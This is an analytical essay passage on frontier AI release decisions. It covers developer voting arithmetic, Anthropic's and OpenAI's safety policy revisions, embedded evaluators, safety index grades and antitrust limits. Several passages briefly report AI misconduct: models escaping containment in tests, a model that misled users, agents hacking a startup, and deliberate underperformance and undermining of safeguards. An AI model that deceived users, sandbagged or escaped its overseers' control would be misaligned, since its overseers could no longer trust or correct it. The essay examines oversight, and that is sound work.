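Developers could reduce the problem by telling one another what they had decided and why. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, and each of five developers judges correctly nine times in ten. If one thinks the model is safe and the other four think it is unsafe, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is unsafe. The developer that thought it was safe should change its mind, even if nobody can force it to. But it would need to know that the others held back because of danger, since a company may also delay a model because it lacks computing power or wants to improve the product.

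A binding agreement could require at least three of the five developers to judge a model safe before anyone released it. The chance of an unsafe release would then fall from 41% to just under 1%. Requiring all five to agree would lower the chance further, but would also block many safe releases. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model unsafe, at least one of them would block its release 41% of the time.

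These benefits require everyone who could release such a model to take part. If a sixth developer did not join the majority agreement and had the same 10% chance of error, the overall chance of an unsafe release would rise from just under 1% to almost 11%.

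## Whether companies can be trusted to judge their own models

When no binding rule applies, the decision to release a model depends on the developer's judgement. The developer has to be able to recognise that a model is dangerous, and be willing to accept that conclusion even if it costs the company money.

Companies have both overestimated and underestimated the risks of their models. OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2 in 2019 and later found no strong evidence of any. In 2026 four leading companies failed to contain models during their own tests, and Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. The recent mistakes came from overconfidence, which is more dangerous than excessive caution. But METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, although it thought the company's evidence couldn't rule out misalignment.

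### What a company loses and gains by waiting

A company that delays a release loses sales and some of its lead. Amodei has said that Anthropic was several months ahead of its rivals and probably lost much of that lead when it restricted Mythos, according to a Reuters report cited by Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's IPO prospectus described continuous, overlapping releases as essential to staying at the frontier. OpenAI had similar reasons to release quickly. By the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and competing with Anthropic for business customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

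Employees feel this pressure too. When OpenAI tightened its safety requirements in August, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said staff could not continue the affected work until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Such a rule encourages researchers to build safeguards quickly, but it also gives them a reason to want those safeguards declared good enough.

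Waiting can also be in a company's financial interest. A company that lacks the chips to serve a large model to everyone gives up little by restricting it. Anthropic charged about three times as much for Mythos Preview as it did for Mythos 5.2 seven months later, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. That is consistent with a shortage of computing capacity but doesn't prove there was one.

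Investors may also approve of delays. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. The company had gone public 11 days earlier, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

The rise shows that investors did not punish the delay that morning, but it does not show why they bought. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, and some buyers may have taken the delay as a sign that its unreleased models were very strong. One morning's trading is also weak evidence of how a year's delay would affect the price.

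### The charge that danger is advertising

Some critics think companies call their models dangerous to make them sound impressive. In February 2019 Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2 and spreading fear while making its work harder to reproduce. In a 2026 headline, Tom's Hardware called Mythos "a sales pitch". After Anthropic's November announcement, a critic on social media accused the company of missing its training schedule and presenting the delay as "heroic moral restraint".

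The charge is plausible because a warning attracts attention and few people can test a model that its developer withholds. A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and that July it took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Anthropic extrapolated its count of severe software flaws from a small checked sample, and it planned to charge for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also needed good publicity in November. Nolan reported that days before its listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day trading began.

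Other facts count against the charge. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, said publicly that it was unsure of its decision, and released the full model nine months later. It also reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, which a company trying to keep a reputation for dangerous technology would be unlikely to do. The claims about Mythos have better support, because the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed its hacking skill in separate tests. When OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Astra, it told customers that the product misled its users, which was unlikely to help sell it.

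Anthropic had already disclosed its training delay before the November essay appeared. According to Freedom Bunker, the company revealed in its prospectus in late October that it had postponed training a new model by more than a month to protect the weights against theft. The essay added alignment as a reason and made the delay part of a campaign to slow the industry. Outsiders can't see the original schedule, so they can't rule out that Anthropic was also late for ordinary reasons.

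A warning can be both true and profitable, so a company's motives don't show whether its model is dangerous. OpenAI probably overestimated the harm GPT-2 would do. The charge of exaggeration fits some of Anthropic's figures for Mythos, but it does not explain the results of outside tests.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

A company's motives matter more when its own rules work against its interests. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer quoted Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the revisions since then.

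| Date | Selected change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model instead of three | Frequent assessments left too little time to develop better tests |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities don't fall into neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weapons misuse is likelier to come through a jailbreak than through stolen weights |
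| February 2026 | No more commitment to pause alone; new risk reports and safety goals | A careful company's pause could leave careless ones in front |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

The timing of two changes at Anthropic gives some reason for suspicion. The company relaxed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. It dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026, the day it gave its staff wide access to Mythos Preview. But an employee who led the February rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, so the new model can't be the only reason for it.

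Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models had come out by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

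One executive put it more bluntly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

The argument about competitors is a good one, particularly against a long pause. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would stop while careless developers carried on, had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before having to decide whether to keep it.

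Outside judgements of version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) differed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections and had added the risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited it with admitting this openly instead of quietly changing the rules before a release.

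The July version makes narrower promises about pausing, which concern "highly capable" models that can automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match their protections before going ahead. Neither promise applies if just one close rival is careless, although Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause.

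These promises now concern the present or near future. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the threshold for accelerated AI research.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and what to do next. If their reasoning relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. This makes the competition argument harder to use, but everyone who must approve the report is still part of Anthropic's governance.

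### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a more direct concession to competition. Under one clause, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" in response to a less careful rival, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune reported criticism of the clause in April 2025.

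OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which is a real check because it can't properly use the clause in secret. Staying "more protective" than a rival is a weak condition if the rival has almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk would restrict OpenAI the most, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

The same revision took persuasion out of the framework and left it to other policies. It also placed deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards in a research category, outside the rules that can block a release. Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much such behaviour can matter. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI announced another rewrite that August. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its own model Critical, which required stronger safeguards. It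 then judged those safeguards sufficient and released the model.

A company's written rules do not fully predict what it will do. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that its framework's thresholds largely did not cover. Both companies used their discretion to be more careful than their rules required, but they could also use it to be less careful, and outsiders would find it harder to object.

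In December 2025, eight of the twelve policies that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contained conditions for halting development. By July 2026, four of the eight companies with such policies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). When each company's caution depends on what the others do, one careless developer can lead all of them to loosen their rules.

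### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They could correct a developer's judgement without the developer having to publish its secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving METR this access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

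| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the company | Four months; agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the parties have yet to agree on a wider study of monitoring |
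| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Six METR employees have office space and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Days before that article, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers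 could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

In its November report on the pace of Anthropic's research, METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so the public had little means of checking the finding.

Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors embedded at the company publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*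 (2026) that its right to explain such limits publicly is an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer said that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, Mowshowitz notes.

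Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI's staff can connect a new model to Slack, so the model may have access to messages that the people assessing it are not allowed to read.

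Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also thought the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over access that Altman had promised. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

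Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, but his more basic criticism was that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's role at Anthropic comes closer to that. But the security specialist Jacob Krell argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people may be too few to audit a frontier company. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but banks can't choose their examiners, and bank regulators can order banks to change what they do.

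California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are only allegations, but the court may eventually see more than any assessor, because the state can demand internal documents and messages that OpenAI would not choose to share.

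### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies as a whole. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, applying fixed standards but weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

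| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

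Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers also found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy to protect employees who report wrongdoing.

The index has several weaknesses. The institute could not verify what companies told it, and a company that discloses little may score badly even if its private practices are good. Companies gain credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence before it is safe, so the scores partly reward agreement with the institute's views. The area on safety frameworks uses indicators from SaferAI, whose own study gave similarly low marks, so the two results are not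 fully independent. The evidence predates the breach at Hugging Face, the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and METR's move into Anthropic. The wide gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is more informative than the order within either group.

### Antitrust law and joint restraint

Companies would lose less by delaying a release if their rivals delayed too, but American antitrust law makes it risky for them to arrange this. The law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If four companies agreed to launch no new models before March, their customers would lose the benefit of competition between them, much as if the companies had fixed their prices. Such an agreement may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A rule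 that three of five developers must approve each release would face a similar objection, because it would let companies block a competitor's product.

Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

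Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, and the companies' behaviour suggests there wasn't one. Freedom Bunker reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Still, the suit gives company lawyers reason to worry about even harmless conversations.

A broad antitrust waiver would also be risky, because the largest companies could use safety standards to keep newcomers out. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the companies to police themselves without forming a cartel. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could make clear that companies may warn one another about a jailbreak or share testing methods, but may not divide up the market or agree on launch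 dates.

Companies hesitate to promise one another a pause because of antitrust law. That law doesn't prevent a company from pausing alone, keeping its earlier promises or publishing the score a model must reach before release. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for binding rules, even rules that would slow all of them down.
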